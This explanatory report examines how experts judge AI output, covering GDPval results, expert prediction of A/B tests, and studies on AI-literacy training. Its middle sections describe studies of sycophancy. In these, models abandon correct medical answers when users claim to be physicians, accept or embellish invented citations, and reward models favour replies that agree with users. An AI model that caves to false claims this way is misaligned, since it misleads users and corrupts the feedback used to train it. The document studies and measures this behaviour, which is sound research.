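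A win rate also counts a loss caused by a dangerous error the same as one caused by dull writing. Other experts re-examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost and most often found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of their ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the AI's work.

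However, they re-examined only the losses. If a grader had preferred a polished report with a dangerous error in it, it would have counted as a win and nobody would have looked again. A developer worried about errors that experts miss would learn more by sending a sample of the wins for a second review.

### Later results

Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the best model at roughly 74% wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

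Taken at face value, the April figure means that graders preferred the human professional's work only about 15% of the time. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Both results can be right. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and need a single response, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Graders can also prefer a model's report to a person's without finding it good enough to use. Newer models may also have become better at producing the polish that graders reward, which can't be ruled out from a win rate alone.

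### Fifteen experts and an answer key

Neither MedArena nor GDPval shows how often the preferred answer was correct, because the experts' opinions were the only standard. Web design has a better standard in the A/B test, where a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, then counts how many in each group buy or sign up.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes 15 web-conversion experts, whose job is to turn more visitors into customers. Each had run A/B tests for at least two years. They looked at screenshots from 50 real tests and predicted which page had won. All 50 results were statistically significant, and an expert's answer didn't count if they recognised the test.

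The experts were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Their majority vote was correct on 24 of the 50, and their high-confidence answers were correct 49.3% of the time.

Yet they agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.53. Since half the answers were A and half were B, that means two experts typically gave the same answer on about 76% of the tests. If their mistakes had been independent, agreement at that level would imply that each expert was right about 86% of the time, because

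0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76

A developer who had the experts' answers but not the results could easily have made that inference, and would have overestimated their accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points.

Dooskin also estimated how many independent opinions the panel was worth. The standard formula is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their answers to the same question. With 15 experts and a correlation of 0.54, the panel was worth about 1.8 independent experts. A thousand experts would have been worth 1.85.

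AI judges behaved similarly. On a larger set of tests from the same source, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other (kappa of 0.74) far more than with the real results (about 0.2). Dooskin suggests that people and models have absorbed the same folk wisdom about what sells.

### How far the result can be trusted

The study comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and so benefits if human experts look bad. Squoosh calls the result exploratory, and with only 50 tests, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 38% to 58%.

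The choice of tests may also explain much of the result. The tests came from a design agency's library, where the redesigned page beat the original in 76% of the tests with a recorded winner. Dooskin picked 25 tests that the original had won and 25 that the redesign had won, so that guessing would not help. The library contained only about 30 statistically significant wins for the original, in which a professional's idea of an improvement had made the page worse, and the study used most of them.

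Experts who shared the designers' taste and chose the redesign every time would agree perfectly with one another and be right on exactly half of the 50 tests. Across the whole library, the same habit would make them right 76% of the time. The actual experts may therefore have applied a consistent theory to a set of tests with unusually many exceptions to it, so their low score doesn't show that they were guessing.

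The library is biased toward successes, since agencies like to display them. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments improve their main measure, and experts elsewhere have not done well either. Dooskin cites a survey in which more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3 correct, slightly worse than guessing if each test had three possible outcomes (a win for either page or no clear difference).

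### What carries over to AI answers

The web experts were predicting what thousands of strangers would do, and a screenshot may not contain enough information for that. The finding is therefore weak evidence about factual questions, where an expert can recognise a mistake or look up the answer, as a pharmacist can when checking a dose.

A/B tests are more relevant when the value of an answer depends on what somebody does after reading it. Whether a message persuades a suicidal person to seek help, or a sales plan brings in customers, is much closer to the kind of question an A/B test answers than to a question about a dose. On MedArena, presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons clinicians gave for their votes on patient communication, such as explaining a medicine in simple terms. The clinicians were judging what would be clear to a patient, but no patient took part. They may well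 have been right, since doctors talk to patients every day, but agreement among more clinicians would be poor evidence that they were.

Even on factual questions, experts new to AI may share the misleading assumption that a polished answer reflects careful work. None of these studies tested this directly. MedArena's published results don't include an agreement rate, because usually only the clinician who asked a question voted on the answers.

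A developer could measure the experts' accuracy directly by mixing in pairs where evidence other than expert opinion has already shown which answer is better. For example, someone might have checked a dose against the label, looked up a citation, or tested two leaflets on patients. The test would need a few hundred pairs to be reasonably precise, since 50 pairs left a margin of about 10 percentage points either way in the web study. Hiring more experts to judge the same 50 would hardly have narrowed that margin.

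## How models respond to users who claim expertise

MedArena's clinicians voted on finished answers. Professionals who use a chatbot at work also argue with it, and the model may then abandon a correct answer. Experts often mention their profession when they correct someone, so it matters whether a claim to expertise makes a model more likely to do so.

### Agreement in preference data

The choices people make when they compare answers are part of the cause. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula, much like the one for style on MedArena, to find which features predicted people's choices.

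Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers had an advantage too. But training can enlarge a weak preference, as it does with the preference for longer answers. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat the user's mistakes. It already did both to some extent before that stage, so preference data can't be the only cause.

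The researchers also showed crowd workers two replies to a user with a misconception, one that corrected the user and one that agreed persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the more difficult misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's misconception. An expert who argues with a model is defending their own belief, so they have more reason to prefer the reply that agrees.

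### When a physician disputes a correct answer

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured how often models give in to users' false medical claims. They took 500 questions with verified answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health. A language model wrote a plausible false claim about each question, and a licensed physician checked the claims. In half of the set-ups, a simulated user included the false claim in the first question. In the other half, the model answered first, and the researchers counted only cases where the answer was correct and the user then disputed it. The user claimed to be a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician. The researchers tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and repeated each set-up ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

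The table shows how often each model went over to the false claim after first answering correctly.

| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33% | 0.40% | 0.41% | 0.50% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.87% | 2.41% | 2.40% | 5.08% | 2.69% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.35% | 5.59% | 13.08% | 8.53% | 8.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.15% | 7.50% | 12.62% | 10.56% | 9.45% |
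| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.78% | 13.21% | 12.69% | 20.81% | 14.12% |
| **All models** | 5.05% | 5.77% | 8.15% | 9.01% | 6.99% |

When a user claimed to be a physician, the odds of the model giving in were 2.62 times those for a layperson, comparing roles on the same question and the same model. The bottom row alone would give a factor of only about 1.9, because it combines many questions on which models almost never give in with a few on which they often do.

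The choice of model mattered more than the user's claimed profession. Users who claimed to be physicians persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to abandon a correct answer in 0.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for DeepSeek's model.

The models also didn't always give in more often to roles with more real authority. Mistral's model and Qwen2.5 gave in most often to medical students, and Mistral's gave in less often to nurses than to laypeople. Each role had its own opening phrase, such as "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that...", so the wording may explain some of these differences.

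Across both kinds of set-up, models gave in on 16.6% of questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics. Models may be less certain about figures on prevalence and risk, and a doctor's memory of them could easily be out of date.

GPT-OSS-120B also judged all of the answers, including its own. Its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 480 trials (a kappa of 0.866), so using it as the judge probably didn't distort the results much. No real physicians argued with the models, and real ones might be either more or less persuasive.

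### Verified answers and invented sources

Ping and colleagues tested one possible remedy by putting the verified answer in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. When the false claim came with the first question, the rate of giving in fell from 3.73% to 1.34%. When the user disputed an answer the model had already given, the rate fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%.

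The second pair of figures probably understates the benefit. Models presumably got more first answers right when they had the verified answer, so more hard questions reached the stage where the user objected. For the same question and model, the odds that the model gave in were 2.3 times higher without the verified answer. But a legal or medical tool that retrieves the right document can still abandon the answer in it when an expert objects.

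In some set-ups, the user backed up the false claim by citing an invented journal article or guidelines from an invented organisation. Whether this worked depended on when the user cited the source.

| Support for the false claim | Claim in the first question | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.08% | 5.67% |

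Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning that two of the models wrote before they replied. When the user presented invented evidence after an answer, 24.1% of the sentences in that reasoning assessed the user's claim and its source. When the evidence came with the question, the share was 18.2%, perhaps because the models also had to answer the question. In one example, Qwen3 identified a citation as implausible when the user presented it to challenge an answer. When the same kind of citation came with the question, the model accepted it and made up an author and a study method for it.

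This is a reasonable account, but a model's written reasoning may not describe what led to its answer. The pattern was also not universal. Citing a single invented article made Qwen2.5 more likely to give in after a correct answer (12.55%, against 7.91% with no source).

For most of the models, contradicting a correct answer without giving evidence was the most effective way to overturn it, and this is also the quickest correction for a busy expert to type.

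### Why studies disagree about claimed expertise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that users' claimed expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with them. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"). On average, the models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time. When users described their level as beginner, intermediate or advanced, the level changed a model's agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. They also found that the models' internal activity for the three levels largely overlapped, and concluded that models do not represent a user's authority at all.

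Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, reached the opposite conclusion with 11 models. They added a line after each question saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. On medical exam questions, a wrong hint from a first-year medical student lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy by 1.9 points. The same hint from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points and left the model more confident in its wrong answers. A correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, so the deference also had benefits.

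The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Mammen and colleagues measured the probabilities each model gave to the answer options, without letting it write any reasoning first. Some models scored close to chance this way, and a few scored higher after a wrong hint than with no hint.

The choice of models can't explain the conflict. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Wang and colleagues had found no effect. Its accuracy fell most when a wrong hint came from a board-certified physician, and fell less with each step down in rank.

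Wang and colleagues found that models followed a user's own opinion ("I believe") more than a reported one ("they believe"). This difference can't explain whether rank matters, because rank mattered both in Mammen's reported hints and when Ping's users spoke for themselves.

Three other differences seem more promising:

- **What the title says.** A board-certified physician is an obvious authority on a medical exam question. "Advanced" is much vaguer, particularly across 57 subjects.
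- **Which questions count.** Joswin and colleagues counted only questions that the model otherwise answered correctly, as Ping and colleagues did after a challenge. Wang and colleagues counted all of them, including those where the model had no good answer to give up.
- **How readily the model follows anyone.** A model that already accepts most unsupported opinions has less room to defer further to an expert.

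*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the last of these. The researchers tested larger models on medical exam questions and measured how often each switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, adjusted for random switching. When the user said "I think the correct answer is x", scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.10. Adding "I am a medical expert" raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 0.04 to 0.27 and Mistral Large 3's from 0.10 to 0.31, but GPT-4o's only from 0.03 to 0.06. The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at 0.05 or below with the expert claim, but its table gives 0.17. The table also shows an 11-point loss of accuracy, which fits the higher figure.

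Much of the effect disappeared when Christophe and colleagues moved the user's title to the system prompt ("You are an assistant to a medical expert") and left only the opinion in the user's message. Studies of the same models can therefore get very different results depending on where the prompt mentions expertise.

### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

It also matters whether the authority is the user or a source the user cites. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with one of two notes endorsing the same wrong answer. One note began "According to the verified source", and the other "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The note citing a verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven models, and in most of them it had a larger effect than the note from the self-described expert. Gemini-3.1-Pro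 resisted both.

To test whether the two effects work the same way inside a model, Kumar and Chopra recorded internal activity with and without each note. They treated the average difference as that note's pattern and subtracted it while the model was answering. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for sources lowered agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the pattern for users lowered agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing either pattern reduced agreement with users by about the same amount.

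The hints in Mammen's study ("a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B") resemble a cited source more than a user who disagrees, which may explain part of the stronger effect.

The way an organisation stores an expert's correction could matter as much as who made it. For example, a hospital might save a physician's corrections in a database that its AI system searches, labelled as expert-verified. If one of those corrections is wrong, the model may be more likely to accept it from the database than from the physician in conversation.

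### Steering a model's estimate of the user

Researchers have also directly changed how a model represents its user. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a blog post from August 2026, describes an experiment with Llama-2-13b-chat, an old and fairly weak model. Earlier work had found that simple detectors could read the model's estimate of a user's education from its internal activity, and that adding to this activity could change the estimate.

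The experiment used 1,000 school maths problems. In each conversation the model had given the correct answer, and the user insisted on a wrong one without giving a reason. A reader objected that it is sensible to defer to someone who probably knows better. The experimenter then ran the reverse test, in which the conversation contained a wrong answer from the model and the user supplied the right one.

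| Steering | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |

A random disturbance of the same size changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the estimate of education.

Both extremes have problems. With the "educated" setting, the model accepted nearly every correction, and its concessions were the shortest, which suggests that it did not redo the sum. With the "uneducated" setting, it rejected more than a third of valid corrections, which is unfair to the users who made them.

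Which setting gives more correct final answers depends on v, the share of user corrections that are valid. The unsteered model ends up right in 0.86v + 0.38(1 − v) of conversations, and the model steered towards "educated" in 0.995v + 0.03(1 − v). The steered model is right more often only if v is above about 72%. The reader's argument for deference therefore holds for this model if educated users are right in roughly three out of four disputes.

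### When deferring to an expert is rational

Experts may be right less often than that when they dispute a good model's answer, even if they are good at spotting errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 95% of the time, and an expert objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The expert would then be right in about 30% of the disputes.

| Of 1,000 answers | Number | Expert objects |
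|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 40 |
| Right | 950 | 95 |

The expert objects to 135 answers, of which 40 are wrong. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared,

P(wrong | objection) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

An objection raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 30%. That is a good reason to recheck the answer, and in medicine it could be a good reason not to act on it until someone has. But the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, a model that gave in to every objection would fix at most 40 and spoil 95, so its accuracy would drop from 95% to 89.5% or lower. If it instead rechecked each disputed answer and judged correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy would rise to nearly 98%.

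The conclusion from this example depends on its numbers. This expert is eight times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If the model were right only 85% of the time, an answer the expert objected to would have about a 59% chance of being wrong, and it would be sensible for the model to give in on a yes-or-no question. So a model should defer less to the same expert as the model becomes more accurate. An expert who rarely objects to right answers, or who gives a reason that the model can check, deserves more deference.

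Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derived the general condition for yes-or-no questions. Changing answers after a disagreement improves accuracy only if

b / h > a / (1 − a)

where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the share of its wrong answers that it changes, and h is the share of its right answers that it changes. At 90% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 9, and at 95% it has to exceed 19.

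The test used 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, and gave the model the relevant text. The objection came from "another assistant", in some cases one specialised in the field, rather than from a person. All five models in the main test lost accuracy after the specialist disagreed, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. In a related test where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini changed 70% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.5. Because 91.8% of its initial answers were right, it needed a ratio above 11 to avoid losing accuracy, and its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

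The reliability of the source had some effect on how models responded. When the description of the specialist included "but they may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers, compared with 7.8% without those words. An expert who wants an honest second opinion could add the same words.

### Results on newer models

Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 of the questions. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy after the specialist disagreed, and Grok-4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer. It was the only model in the study to avoid a loss, because it changed enough wrong answers relative to right ones.

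*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that when physicians disagreed with models, the models still ended on the correct answer more often than on the physician's wrong one. Mistakes were more persuasive when they came from more senior physicians. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under increasing pressure and found that larger models resisted much better, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in. The study used only ten patient records, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

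Users can change a recent model's answer without claiming a professional title. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested.

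If a doctor objects to a correct diagnosis, the model may switch to a different one that matches neither its original answer nor the doctor's view. This could be harder to recognise as sycophancy because the model doesn't appear to be agreeing with the doctor.

### How a mistake returns as confirmation

Suppose a physician wrongly believes that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. A model correctly answers that it isn't. The physician objects and mentions 20 years in obstetrics, and the model apologises and agrees. Its agreement now looks like a second opinion, although it only repeats the physician's own belief.

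A model's agreement is evidence that a user is right only to the extent that the model agrees more often with correct users than with mistaken ones. Llama-2, when steered towards "educated", accepted 99.5% of valid corrections and 97% of wrong ones. A user who was 70% sure of a correction before the model accepted it should be about 70.5% sure afterwards. If the user had instead asked a neutral yes-or-no question in a new conversation, agreement from a model that is right 95% of the time would justify raising 70% to about 98%, provided that the model and the user don't tend to make the same mistakes.

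The physician in this example lacked a piece of medical knowledge, as every doctor sometimes does, and the model supplied it. But because the physician also lacked AI literacy, they treated the model's changed answer as evidence about the drug, and so took it as confirmation of a mistake that could have been corrected.

The mistake can then enter the training data. If the chatbot shows two replies and asks which is better, the physician will probably choose the one that agrees with them, and the record will show only that an obstetrician preferred it.

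Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that this problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person's misconception affects both the prompt and the ratings. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it. If they are right, MedArena's votes may reflect the clinicians' own misconceptions more than independent raters' votes would.

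Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a correct one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers generated several replies to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, having more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

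In the simplest version of the analysis, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting is the usual Bradley–Terry gap, ln(P / (1 − P)), averaged over pairs of replies, where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply. Because this is an average of log-odds, a few very clear verdicts can outweigh many weak ones. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs, and only 1% do in a tenth, the average is slightly below zero and the reward model scores correction higher on average. A small number of comparisons in which almost every rater recognises the error could therefore shift the reward model substantially towards correction, but misconceptions that many experts share are the least likely to produce such comparisons.

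A model trained on the biased choices would be more likely to agree with the next physician who believes the drug is safe. After enough training, it might give the wrong answer even to a neutral question, so asking one in a new conversation would no longer expose the mistake. There is evidence for the separate steps, but nobody has followed a single expert's error through the whole cycle. Shapira and colleagues also expect little amplification where the original model is confident regardless of what the user believes, so the risk is greatest on questions where it was already unsure.

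One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. This requires knowing which beliefs are false, and a developer who hired experts because there was no answer key doesn't know this. It would be easier to have one physician write the question and another rate the replies. The ratings would then not depend on the first physician's personal misconceptions, but this would not help if both physicians wrongly believed that a drug was safe.

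## Whether knowing about AI makes people better judges of it

The evidence that knowing about AI makes people better judges of it is mixed, and studies use "knowing about AI" to mean quite different things, such as taking a course in it, using chatbots often or feeling that one understands them. Teaching experts about AI might help in some cases. For example, an obstetrician who knew how easily chatbots give in when challenged might have put less weight on the model's apology.

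### Three robots running the same program

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without an AI background judge a machine's explanations (XAI stands for explainable AI). One group was 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course. The other was 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who said they knew nothing about AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

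Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and needed robots to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. They watched videos of three robots that ran the same program and made exactly the same moves, both when they succeeded and when they failed. Only the displayed explanations differed.

| Robot | What it displayed with each move |
|---|---|
| A | A reason for the move, in everyday language |
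| B | A plain statement, such as "I will move right" |
| C | A row of unlabelled numbers from the program |

The program used Q-learning, which gives each possible move a number that estimates how much future reward it will bring. It then makes the move with the highest number. These numbers show which move the program favours but not why. Participants couldn't easily tell even which move it favoured, because the researchers didn't say what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

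Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. AI students and people without AI knowledge both ranked Robot A best overall, but they disagreed about Robots B and C. AI students' odds of ranking Robot C higher were about 2.2 times those of people without AI knowledge, who tended to rank Robot B more favorably.

The AI students found Robot C harder to understand than Robot B but rated it as more intelligent. One wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence", and others expected to use the numbers to debug the robot. The students had already sat exams on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, but only a small minority worked out that the robot chose the highest number, and even fewer guessed what the numbers measured.

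Some people without AI knowledge trusted the numbers because they could not understand them. "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one explained. They had a better reason to like Robot B. Its statement "I will move right" explained nothing, but viewers could compare it with what the robot then did, and several took the match as a sign that it was working properly.

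Both groups liked Robot A's explanations best. A separate system, which had learned from human explanations, generated them to sound as if a person had made the moves. They could help a viewer see what a move was for, but they did not show how the program had chosen it.

The written comments are better evidence than the rankings. Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so they couldn't say that three robots running the same program were equally intelligent. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to study AI, so a liking for numbers may have led some students to the course, rather than the course giving them that liking.

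### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a series of steps before they answer. These steps may not describe how the model reached its answer, though it is natural to read them that way. A model produces text in small pieces, calculating each one from everything before it, including the question and its own earlier sentences. Writing out steps improves the final answer, but the text does not show the calculations, and a sentence can affect them in ways that have little to do with what it means to a reader.

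Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in an AI model's reasoning affect later ones. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence, kept all the others and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. If the target's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They switched off random variation in the output, so any change had to come from the deletion.

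Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question listed four sentences that came before a target, exactly one of which affected it, and included a hint about how the target would change without that sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best person scored 48%.

Agreement among readers was an unreliable sign of the right answer here too. On half of the questions, at least half of the readers picked the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek's reasoning. They scored 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing, so their intuitions about Qwen tended to mislead them.

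In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting one of the other options, an earlier sentence that gave the length of each sprint, made no difference, even though it looks like the obvious source.

This example also shows that the test can miss a sentence the model used but didn't need. The question still gave the length of the sprints, so the model could get it from there after the earlier sentence was removed. Readers who chose the obvious option may therefore have been right about which fact the model was using, and the score of 29% probably exaggerates how badly they misunderstood the text.

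Experience with AI made no measurable difference. The 68 readers who were already familiar with this kind of reasoning text scored 29%, and the 12 who were not scored 30%. People who used AI often did no better than those who used it rarely. But using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people how it works, and more specific knowledge might have helped. Someone who knew that the question stays in the model's input could have seen that deleting a fact the reasoning repeats from the question would probably change little.

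A doctor reviewing a model's reasoning can tell from medical knowledge alone that a step is false, but not whether that step caused the wrong recommendation. Developers who ask experts to mark "where the model went wrong" will get useful factual corrections, but they should test any claim about the cause by changing the step and running the model again.

### Estimating one's own score

People also have to judge how well they are doing with AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and then estimate how many they got right. In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT-4o. The second study offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI.

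| | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores, but people overestimated their results by about as much with it as without it, so the study provides little evidence that AI caused the overconfidence.

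Participants who used ChatGPT also filled in a questionnaire about their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so claimed understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Someone well above average in claimed technical understanding (by one standard deviation) would typically overestimate by less than one extra question out of 20.

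The direction of the effect is still surprising, since one might expect technical knowledge to make people more careful. Participants who claimed this knowledge scored no higher than the others but estimated their scores higher, which made the gap between their estimated and actual scores larger. In the second study, their confidence was also a worse guide to which of their answers were right, although there was no clear sign of this in the first study. Developers could be making a mistake if they give extra weight to confident raters with a technical background.

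The questionnaire may partly measure self-confidence. People who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI, which would produce the same correlation even if the knowledge itself did no harm. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported literacy may not translate into skill.

Knowing how often ChatGPT gets such questions right would have been more useful. Participants in the first study thought that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 on its own, but it averaged 13.7. Anyone who had given ChatGPT's true average as their own estimate would have done better than most. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, that AI literacy can be very technical without helping people work well with AI.

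### Confidence outside one's own field

Knowledge of medicine or law might come with too much confidence, as technical knowledge of AI can. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, proposes that experts apply reasoning that works in their own field to problems that look similar but work differently. Because the vocabulary and patterns are familiar, the experts do not notice that they have left their field. Their professional standing then discourages them and others from doubting their judgement. Mars expects the error to be worst when experts are pressed to judge quickly and when feedback comes late.

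On this view, experts will do worse than beginners on such problems, because beginners have no misleading habits to rely on and so proceed more carefully. This is a stronger claim than saying that experts can be overconfident.

The idea fits Steven Schwartz, who used his knowledge of gaps in legal databases to explain why a case was missing. But nobody knows whether someone with no legal training would have been more suspicious. Mars presents no new data and says an experimental test is still to come. The research Mars cites doesn't settle the matter either. In one example, surgeons recommended intervention far more often than internists did for identical cases. That suggests training shapes judgement, but both groups were doctors, so the comparison can't show that expertise made anyone worse than a beginner.

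A direct test could ask pharmacists and people without medical training which references in a model's answer are real. If Mars is right, the pharmacists should make more mistakes and be more confident in them. Until someone runs such a test, transitive expert error is a plausible hypothesis about why experts trust AI output, but there is no direct evidence that their expertise is the cause.

### What training has changed

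Comparisons between people who already know about AI and people who don't can't show what would happen if the second group took a course. Experiments can test this more directly, and the effect seems to depend on what the course teaches.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) randomly assigned 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to two kinds of training. Everyone watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then watched a second video with five general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to look out for agreement from the chatbot, leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence. Before and after the training, participants ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version.

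The chatbot tended to repeat people's mistakes. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, its recommendations contained about 0.26 more wrong items. After the training on sycophancy, it was much less likely to put a wrong item where the user had put it (the odds fell to about a quarter, relative to the change in the other group). But it was just as likely to include the wrong items somewhere, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

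The group that learned about sycophancy started with chatbot answers that followed their mistaken order more closely, so part of the improvement may have been a return to normal. The experiment also can't show whether general AI literacy helps, because both groups were taught it.

A French study that included practice had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers. They then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

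| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using one | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. This is encouraging, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and the final comparison of 116 pupils left out another 27 who attended but missed the test. A 2025 preprint that Clerc and colleagues cite reported no drop in over-reliance after a different short course.

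These two experiments suggest that people benefit more from practising a check than from watching a video about it. They can't establish this, because the participants, tasks and measures all differed, and neither study compared practice to being given facts alone. The French workshop also left out recognising sycophancy and checking facts against outside sources, two skills that experts rating AI answers particularly need.

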